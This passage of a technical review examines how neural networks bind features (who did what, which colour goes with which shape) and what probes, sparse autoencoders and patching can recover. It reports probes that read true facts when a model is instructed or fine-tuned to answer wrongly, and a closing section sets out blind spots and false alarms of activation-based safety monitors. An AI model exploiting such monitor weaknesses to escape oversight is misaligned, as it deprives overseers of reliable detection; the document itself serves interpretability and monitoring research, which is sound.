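Such a code is still a tensor product, with places as roles. The linear result is therefore evidence against one choice of fillers and roles, not against tensor products in general. Huang and colleagues didn't test for a code based on places. If the model uses one, a linear probe should be able to read from the summary token which colours are in a given part of the image.

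### What the patches keep

The patch tokens contain nearly all the binding information. The attention probe weighted the patches separately for each object, and when the object was present, the largest weight almost always fell on a patch that showed it. A patch that shows one object has only one colour and one shape to combine, so the model keeps objects apart mostly by representing them in different patches.

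In *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026) found a similar gap in SigLIP, a vision model trained on captioned images. Each scene contained one small target, such as a red circle, among 10 to 50 other objects. The researchers swapped the target's colour or shape with another object's, which left the overall counts of colours and shapes unchanged. A probe had to identify the target both before and after the swap.

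Probes that read the summary vector or the average of all patches got both answers right at most 3.5% of the time, compared with 2.8% by chance. A probe that learned which patches to attend to reached 93.5%. When the image contained only the target, every probe was almost perfect.

Part of this gap is due to clutter. A change that affects four of SigLIP's 729 patches shifts the average over all patches by only about half a percent of the change in those four. When Michalkiewicz and colleagues made every object black and asked only for the target's shape, which requires no binding of colour to shape, the whole-image probes still did much worse than the attention probe (54–59% against 94%, with chance at 25%). But in the coloured scenes, the whole-image probes also seemed to count features. Increasing the distractors with the target's shape from one to three raised the patch-averaging probe's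 accuracy by 28 points, while the same increase in distractors with the alternative target shape lowered it by 25.

On questions about the colours of objects in photographs, selecting image patches based on the question raised accuracy on pairs of questions from about 4% to 17%. A readout given the relevant location reached 33%. Annotation errors and objects with several colours probably limited all these scores. Still, a failure to read bindings from a summary vector doesn't show that the image model lacks them.

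### Confusing objects that share a feature

A model that searches image patches one feature at a time can make mistakes even when the patches are separate. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, finds a target such as a green T. They first compared its vectors for single letters in four colours and four shapes. A compositional code, in which letters that share a colour or shape have similar vectors, predicted the similarities well (r = 0.93). A conjunctive code, with an unrelated vector for each combination, did worse (r = 0.63).

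Even the score of 0.63 is not evidence of a conjunctive component. If letters that share one feature count as half similar, the two idealised patterns correlate at 0.63 with each other, so a purely compositional code would get the same score.

In crowded images, the model attended mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose an object gets an attention score of 2 for matching the target in both colour and shape, 1 for matching in only one, and 0 otherwise. With 33 distractors that share one feature and 16 that share none, softmax gives the target 6.5% of the attention and the 33 similar distractors a combined 79%. Tripling the scores raises the target's share to 37%. So the errors can come from the attention lookup even when every patch holds the right features.

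Haputhanthri and colleagues then trained one version of the model to give each object's coordinates, shape and colour before answering, and another to answer directly. As the coordinate version wrote the coordinates, its attention moved from object to object, much as people's attention does in Treisman and Gelade's theory. Both versions were almost perfect on scenes with one target, but only the coordinate version also did well on scenes with more targets, which should be easier. When the two were trained to count in scenes of up to ten objects, the direct version's accuracy fell to 0% on larger numbers, while the coordinate version still did well. Both versions did poorly on photographs.

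Models that wrote dots in place of the coordinates did worse, so writing more text wasn't enough to produce the full benefit. The coordinates seem to help by directing attention to one place at a time, so the features of different objects no longer compete.

However, models can often answer questions about combinations without seeing the image. In *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, Chodavarapu (2026) replaced the images in a benchmark with plain grey. On questions such as whether the man wears the trousers or the trousers wear the man, six models still scored 66–95%, where chance was 33%. Good results on such questions reveal little about binding unless the models do much worse without the image.

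### How patches get grouped into objects

A large object covers many patches, so the model also has to record which patches belong together. When two objects look the same, colour alone can't show which patches belong to which object. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) tested whether vision transformers use continuity, the principle that parts which form a smooth outline probably belong to one object.

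They drew two identical blobs close together and trained a probe to decide whether two patches came from the same blob. The probe computes x W yᵀ, where x and y are the patch vectors and W is a learned matrix, so it can detect matching tags like those on related words in language models. They then broke up the blobs' outlines by rotating the patches or shuffling them within the area the blobs covered.

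Across seven vision transformers, the probe's best accuracy was 90–99% on intact blobs and 81–87% on scrambled ones, where always giving the more common answer would score about 50%. The high scores on scrambled blobs show that the models also use other cues, such as nearness. Some of the drop may be because the probe was trained only on intact blobs.

Tartaglini and Lepori also found attention heads, mostly in the first four layers, that respond to continuity itself. They moved a patch on the edge of a blob in and out of line with the neighbouring patches. These heads attended from the neighbours to the patch most strongly when the outline was unbroken, and much less when the same patch was rotated. Largely the same heads responded to open curves and to objects in photographs.

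To test whether the heads contribute to grouping, Tartaglini and Lepori replaced the output of each of the five most sensitive heads with its average value. In every model, this reduced the probe's accuracy more for intact blobs than for scrambled ones in at least one layer. The effect was often larger than when they replaced the outputs of randomly chosen heads, but they call the result preliminary. Many models have more than five heads that track continuity, so some random sets probably included such heads.

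## What probes, sparse autoencoders and patching recover under each account

Most researchers who study the internals of language models use general methods, such as sparse autoencoders, vector analogies, linear probes and activation patching, that treat an internal vector as a sum of features. Few fit filler-role equations to the model. The general methods can succeed whether a network binds with atomic pair features, a superposed code or slots, so their success is weak evidence about which of these it uses.

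### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of directions, called features, and describes each internal vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. It is a form of dictionary learning, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, describes as a standard way to explain dense vectors as sparse combinations of unknown ones. The autoencoder processes a vector h in two steps:

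1. The encoder gives each feature an activation, z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc), where ReLU turns negative values into zero.
2. The decoder adds up the features' directions, weighted by their activations: ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Training minimises the difference between h and ĥ, plus a penalty that keeps most activations at zero. Some versions replace the penalty by keeping only the k largest activations. Researchers name the features afterwards by looking at the texts that activate them. McCoy and colleagues recount that strengthening a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made the network's output keep returning to the bridge.

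Suppose we train an autoencoder on vectors that each represent one sentence, such as "cats chase dogs". If the network uses atomic pair features, the autoencoder should find one direction for cats as subject and another for cats as object, but none for cats or the subject role alone, because the network has no such features.

If the network uses a superposed code, the autoencoder should produce the same list, because W(cats ⊗ subject) + W(dogs ⊗ object) is also a sum of fixed directions, one for each pair. The list doesn't show that the directions for cats as subject and cats as object come from the same vector for cats. Subspace slots also lead to this list, except that directions from different slots are at right angles.

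If each word instead has its own token position and the autoencoder reads one token at a time, it may learn a single feature for cats and another for dogs. Researchers then have to look at where each feature is active, or at other features of the same token, to work out who chases whom.

Similarities between feature directions can help distinguish atomic features from features built from shared parts. If cats and lions have similar filler vectors, their subject features should be similar, and usually their object features too. Atomic features don't have to follow this pattern. Researchers will miss the pattern if they only label features one by one.

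### Four methods from one equation

Zhang and McCoy asked what structure could explain why all four methods work. They fitted McCoy and colleagues' equation, h = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b, to vectors from small recurrent networks, three language models and three embedding models, which turn a whole sentence into one vector. The sentences all had the form "the linguist will help the chef". Zhang and McCoy then used each fitted equation to calculate what the other methods should find.

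If we take the network's vector for "2 1 7", subtract the one for "3 1 0" and add the one for "3 5 0", the result should be close to the vector for "2 5 7". This is because, under the equation, the vectors for "3 5 0" and "3 1 0" differ only by W((five − one) ⊗ second). For analogies like this in the recurrent networks, the candidate closest to the result was the right one 99.2% of the time. Offsets calculated from the equation worked at least as well as those from real vectors.

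A linear probe for the word in role j takes three steps:

1. Subtract b from the network's vector and multiply by W⁺, the pseudoinverse of W, which undoes W as far as possible. This recovers the matrix of bindings.
2. Multiply that matrix by the unbinding vector u_j to get the filler.
3. Take the inner product of the result with every known filler vector, and choose the word with the highest score.

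Each of the calculations that produce the scores is linear, so they combine into a single probe:

W_probe = F(u_jᵀ ⊗ I)W⁺ and b_probe = −W_probe b

Here F has one filler vector in each row, and I is the identity matrix. In the earlier example with cats = [1, 0] and dogs = [0, 1], "cats chase dogs" had the matrix [[1, 0], [0.6, 0.8]], and the unbinding vector for subject was [1, −0.75]. If W changes nothing and b is zero, the probe's weights for "the subject is cats" are [[1, −0.75], [0, 0]]. Multiplying each weight by the matching cell of the sentence's matrix and adding the results gives a score of 1. The weights for "the subject is dogs" are [[0, 0], [1, −0.75]], and the same calculation gives 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.

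The calculated probes were usually about as accurate as trained ones. The table shows some of the results:

| Model | Item to identify | Trained probe | Calculated probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (language model) | subject | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | object | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| ModernBERT (embedding model) | subject | 99.3% | 89.6% |
| ModernBERT | object | 96.5% | 91.5% |
| Recurrent network that reverses lists | last item | 100% | 100% |
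| Same network | first item | 58.7% | 57.3% |

The recurrent network reversed every list correctly, so its vector must have contained the first item even though the probes often missed it. Probe accuracy fell steadily from the last item, which the network produced first, back to the first item. An onion code, which stores items more weakly the later the network produces them, would cause this pattern, though Zhang and McCoy didn't test for one.

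The calculated autoencoders had a separate feature for every filler-role pair, with encoder weights set by the same formula. Their mean R², the share of the variation between vectors that a reconstruction reproduces, was 0.96 across the six models, compared with 0.98 for ordinary trained autoencoders.

The autoencoder's high R² is weaker evidence for the equation than it appears. For the language model OLMo-2-13B, the fitted equation explained only 64% of the variation, but the autoencoder built from it reproduced 98%. The equation uses only the words of the sentence, while the autoencoder takes the network's vector as input, so the autoencoder can reproduce variation that the equation doesn't predict. The high R² shows that the features' directions cover most of the variation, but it doesn't show that the vectors are sums of filler-role products.

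For activation patching, Zhang and McCoy used prompts such as "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which the model should complete with "actor". Ordinary patching replaces one vector with the corresponding vector from a prompt about a linguist. They calculated the replacement with the same kind of edit as constituent surgery:

h_new = h − W((actor − linguist) ⊗ subject)

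They did this for each token position in every layer and measured how far each patch moved the model's answer towards "linguist". The effects correlated above 0.999 with those of ordinary patching in all three language models.

### Why these results don't choose between accounts

All these results could also come from atomic pair features. Suppose each pair adds a fixed vector v to the network's representation, and these vectors have no parts in common. The analogy still works, because all the other vectors cancel and leave v(five, second) − v(one, second). A patch can replace v(actor, subject) with v(linguist, subject), and a probe can learn to detect either vector. These results don't require v(linguist, subject) and v(linguist, object) to be related.

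Zhang and McCoy suggest that their probes work because the network uses the same filler vectors in different roles. But their equation had enough dimensions (128 or 256 for the fillers and four for the three roles) to fit an unrelated vector for each filler-role pair.

The results fit dedicated slots equally well. If the roles are orthogonal, each analogy or patch changes the contents of one slot. In the early layers, the successful patches were at the subject's own token, where there may be only one word to replace.

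The held-out-pair test is better evidence for shared parts. When Zhang and McCoy left some noun-role pairs out of the fit for the embedding models, the equation explained 95% of the variation in sentences with those pairs, compared with 97% in other sentences. They didn't build probes, autoencoders or patches from these restricted fits, which would have tested their explanation more directly. For instance, they could have built the patch for "linguist as subject" from an equation fitted without sentences that had a linguist as the subject. That patch should fail if the network used atomic pair features.

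### What a list of 159 features hides

Zhang and McCoy's sentences use five verbs and 77 nouns, and each noun can be the subject or the object. A list of pair features therefore has 77 + 77 + 5 = 159 entries. The equation has 77 + 5 = 82 filler vectors and three role vectors, or 85 in all. A third role for nouns, such as recipient, would add 77 features to the list but only one vector to the equation.

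However, the equation also needs the map W, which has 1,024 columns in the fits to language models and so takes far more numbers to specify than 159 directions of the same length. The equation would be the more compact description if, for example, the words needed only 20 filler dimensions and the roles three, since W would then have 60 columns.

An autoencoder with 159 features can reconstruct the vectors very well without showing how they are built. Researchers may label one feature "linguist as subject" and another "linguist as object", but the two are separate directions in the autoencoder, so anyone who wants to edit what the network represents about linguists has to find both. The list of features also gives no way to work out the direction for a noun in a role it never had in the training data. Shared filler and role vectors would make that possible.

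One way to reveal the parts is to build them into the autoencoder. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an encoder that divides its features into groups. Each group has two sets of detectors, and each feature combines one detector from each set. The feature's activation is √(pq), where p and q are the activations of its two detectors, so the feature is active only if both detectors are. A group with four detectors in one set and eight in the other has 32 features.

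This design is inspired by tensor products, but a single group can't represent "cats chase dogs" if one set of detectors is for words and the other for roles. The detectors for cats, dogs, subject and object would all be active, and so would the false features "dogs as subject" and "cats as object". The autoencoder would have to put the two bindings in different groups.

### Echoes and dark matter

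Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) warned in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* that binding could mislead researchers who look for features. They use "relational composition" to mean the ways a network combines feature vectors to represent relationships. Their arguments are theoretical and use simplified cases.

In one case, a transformer layer adds a transformed copy of the previous token's vector, y, to the current token's vector, x, giving x + Ay. This is a tensor product followed by a linear map, with "current" and "previous" as roles. If tokens have m possible features, an autoencoder will probably find 2m, because each feature v has an "echo", Av, that represents the same feature in the previous token. The slots for current and prior entities that Bogdan and Lindsey later found may be an example, although the two sets of directions were not simple copies of each other.

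Echoes could explain why the best direction for predicting a model's behaviour is sometimes not the best for changing it. Suppose the toxicity of the next word depends 80% on the current word and 20% on the previous one. If toxic words tend to come in runs, a probe that detects toxicity only in the previous word can still predict the next word's toxicity well. But removing the direction it uses would remove only 20% of the influence on the next word.

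Overlapping roles can cause a similar mismatch without any echoes. In the example above, the probe's weights for "the subject is cats" were [[1, −0.75], [0, 0]]. If these weights are added to the network's matrix to make cats the subject, exact unbinding gives an extra 1.56 × cats in the subject role and −0.94 × cats in the object role. In "dogs chase cats", the edit would almost erase the object. Adding cats ⊗ subject instead avoids this, so the direction that detects a binding can be the wrong one for creating it.

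The number of features grows much faster if the network multiplies one content vector by another. A thousand features then have a million possible ordered pairs, many of them too rare for an autoencoder to find. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of "inspiring architecture". If each concept occurred independently in one in a thousand texts, both would occur together in only one in a million. They call information that the usual methods miss "dark matter". They also point to an existing list of features that includes one for prepositions in scientific contexts and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but none for English prepositions in general.

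Wattenberg and Viégas feared that binding vectors, the tags that a model adds to related words, might be effectively random in each text, so that an autoencoder would find no consistent direction to learn. Researchers have since found order codes, which suggests that many tags are more regular.

To test for echoes, Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for one linear map that pairs up many seemingly redundant features. Such a map would also shorten the list of features, since researchers could store one feature from each pair and calculate the other. Wattenberg and Viégas also propose running autoencoders on artificial vectors with known bindings. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes a related experiment with 10 to 100 known features in 50 dimensions. Its features occur together by chance without being bound, so it tests how autoencoders handle combinations in general.

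Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, found that sparse autoencoders can fail even on combinations of concepts that involve no binding. The autoencoders did poorly on combinations absent from training, such as concept 1 with concept 3 after training on 1 with 2 and 2 with 3. A slower method, which searches for the best sparse description of each vector separately, was almost perfect when given the true directions. It fell short of that when it used the directions the autoencoder had learned, so those directions were the main problem.

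The same paper explains why a linear probe can miss concepts that a network stores as a plain sum. Suppose there are a million possible concepts and 100 are active at once. Leaving out constant factors, a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover them, while a linear one needs about 20,000. Many transformers use vectors with about 4,000 dimensions, which falls between the two. A failed linear probe therefore doesn't show that the information is missing or that the network has bound it in some complicated way.

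### Reading out who has which attribute

A probe that detects "Alice" and another that detects "Laos" don't show that Alice lives in Laos. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) combined such probes to read out whole statements, such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos). They used Tulu-2-13b, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2, and short passages that gave each of two people a country, an occupation and a favourite food.

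Ordinary linear probes first identify the names, countries, occupations and foods at individual tokens. The method then uses binding vectors to decide which belong together. To find the directions that these tags use, the researchers took a passage with two people and two countries and did the following:

1. They moved the two people's tags to their midpoint and did the same with the countries' tags. The model could then only guess who lived where, so the probability of a correct answer was about 0.5.
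2. They pushed the first person's vector in some direction x and the first country's in a direction y, and pushed the other pair in the opposite directions.
3. They measured how much this raised the probability of a correct answer. It should rise only if x and y act as matching tags.

The second derivative of this probability with respect to x and y is a matrix that covers every pair of directions, so there was no need to try each pair separately. The matrix's 50 strongest directions, out of 5,120, form the binding subspace. The propositional probe assigns each country, occupation and food to the person whose vector is most similar to its own within this subspace.

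Feng and colleagues built the probes using simple template sentences and tested them on short stories and Spanish translations as well. They compared the probes with simply asking the model questions about the passage. The scores below are the number of statements that are both true and read out, divided by the number that are either:

| Passages | Asking the model | Propositional probes |
|---|---|---|
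| Templates | 100% | 99% |
| Short stories | 98% | 90% |
| Spanish translations | 78% | 78% |
| Templates after "Always answer the opposite." | 49% | 99% |
| Short stories after the same instruction | 48% | 90% |
| Spanish translations after the same instruction | 51% | 76% |
| Spanish, with a model fine-tuned to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0% | 68% |

Replacing the binding subspace with a random one lowered the probes' score on the templates to 33%. A method that found every word but guessed which person each belonged to would score about 36%, so the binding subspace accounts for nearly all the improvement over separate word detectors.

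The misleading instruction changed the model's answers but hardly affected what the probes read. Feng and colleagues conclude that language models often represent a text faithfully even when their answers are unfaithful. The result with the instruction isn't very surprising, because a model has to represent the right answer to give its opposite. The fine-tuned model is a better test, since its prompt contained no instruction to answer wrongly. Its score of 68% is impressive, but the probes got all six statements right for only 9% of passages.

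Gender bias affected the probes too. When people's genders in a passage went against stereotypes about their jobs, the probes made fewer mistakes than the model did in its answers, but did worse than on passages that fit the stereotypes. Some of the bias therefore seems to enter when the model binds a person's gender to a job, before it answers.

The probes' task was also easy. Each category had between 14 and 60 values and stood for only one relation, so the probes never had to distinguish the country someone lives in from the one they left. Their measure of similarity is symmetric, so it could link Alice and Bob in "Alice hired Bob" but not show who hired whom. When a passage had three people, the measure didn't clearly separate the second from the third.

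Later, Dai and colleagues found tags for relations as well as people, which could let such a probe distinguish someone's birthplace from their current city. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that positional information becomes vague in the middle of long lists, so a probe that depends on it would probably confuse neighbouring people there.

Changes over time are a further difficulty. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examined texts in which objects move between boxes, using separate probes for the location of every object, the contents of one box and the objects mentioned. The models collected the relevant information at the last token, when they had to answer, rather than updating a description of the world as they processed the text. A monitor that reads a model's vectors halfway through such a text may therefore find the individual events but no record of where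 everything is at that point.

### Mistakes to expect from a monitor

Suppose a company monitors a language model with one detector for "harm" and another for "the user", and raises an alarm when both are active. The alarm would go off for "the user plans to harm a neighbour", but also for "a neighbour plans to harm the user".

Inferring which objects are in an image from its colours and shapes alone can be unreliable. In Huang and colleagues' images of coloured shapes, only half of the objects that an image's colours and shapes could form were present. Assuming that all of them were present gives the right answer for 71.9% of the 64 possible objects, which is no better than always answering that an object is absent.

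A detector for "the user as the one who harms" would distinguish the two sentences about the neighbour. But if the model uses atomic pair features, detecting anyone else in that role would require separate training examples for each person. A monitor trained on sentences about users might therefore miss "the user's brother plans to harm a neighbour", and good results on the people covered in training would not reveal the problem.

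With a superposed code, the main risk is a false alarm caused by overlapping roles. If the attacker and victim roles have an overlap of 0.6, a detector that uses the attacker's role vector gives the user an attacker score of 0.6 when the user is actually the victim. An alarm threshold of 0.5 would then wrongly flag the sentence. Exact unbinding avoids this error but adds noise. A threshold that is safe for short texts may also be too low once many bindings share the vector.

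If a model stores information in separate slots, a probe that reads only the last token may miss who harms whom, even though the model stored it at an earlier token and can still retrieve it. An edit that removes "harm" from one slot can leave a copy in another. A probe can also find information in a slot even if the model doesn't use that information for the task.

Developers can check for the most basic of these errors by testing a monitor on pairs of sentences with the roles reversed, where only one sentence in each pair should raise an alarm. A monitor that detects words but not their roles gives the same answer to both sentences, so its accuracy is exactly 50% at any threshold.
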